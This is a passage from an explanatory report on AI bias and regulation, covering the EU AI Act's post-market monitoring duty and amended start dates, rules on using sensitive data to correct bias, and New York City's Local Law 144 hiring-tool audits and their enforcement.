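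The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object instead that the government is not allowed to decide what is true.

Whether making a model fairer also makes it less accurate depends on the fix. Gemini's tuning made its historical pictures less accurate. But Anna and Thomas have the same work history, so the chatbot can give them the same advice without losing accuracy, and rewriting the leaflet doesn't reduce accuracy either. An American operator in the service's position would still be wise to show users its written standard.

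### The EU's duty to keep monitoring

The EU AI Act's chapter on post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance comes closest to requiring a pipeline like the employment service's. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A public body counts as the provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name.

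Article 72 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Act's *Entry into Force and Application* article postpones only other parts of the law. But those parts contain the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law of July 2026, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

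Systems already in use by the starting date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether a system is covered could therefore depend on whether a supplier's new model counts as a significant change. A chatbot that only drafts CVs and gives advice may not be high-risk, so the service should first get legal advice on its classification.

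The amending law also affects whether the service can fill the gap in its data about ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if strictly necessary, and must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data. The law does not require anyone to make these checks. National bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can also obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, so the service should expect outsiders to read its records.

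### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to Akin Gump's *Postponement of NYC Law Regulating Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2023). The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city can fine employers for each day they violate the law (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

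The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it doesn't suit a chatbot that drafts CVs. It is also run only once a year, so a change of model can make its results outdated long before the next audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city handled complaints inconsistently, initiated few checks itself and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.
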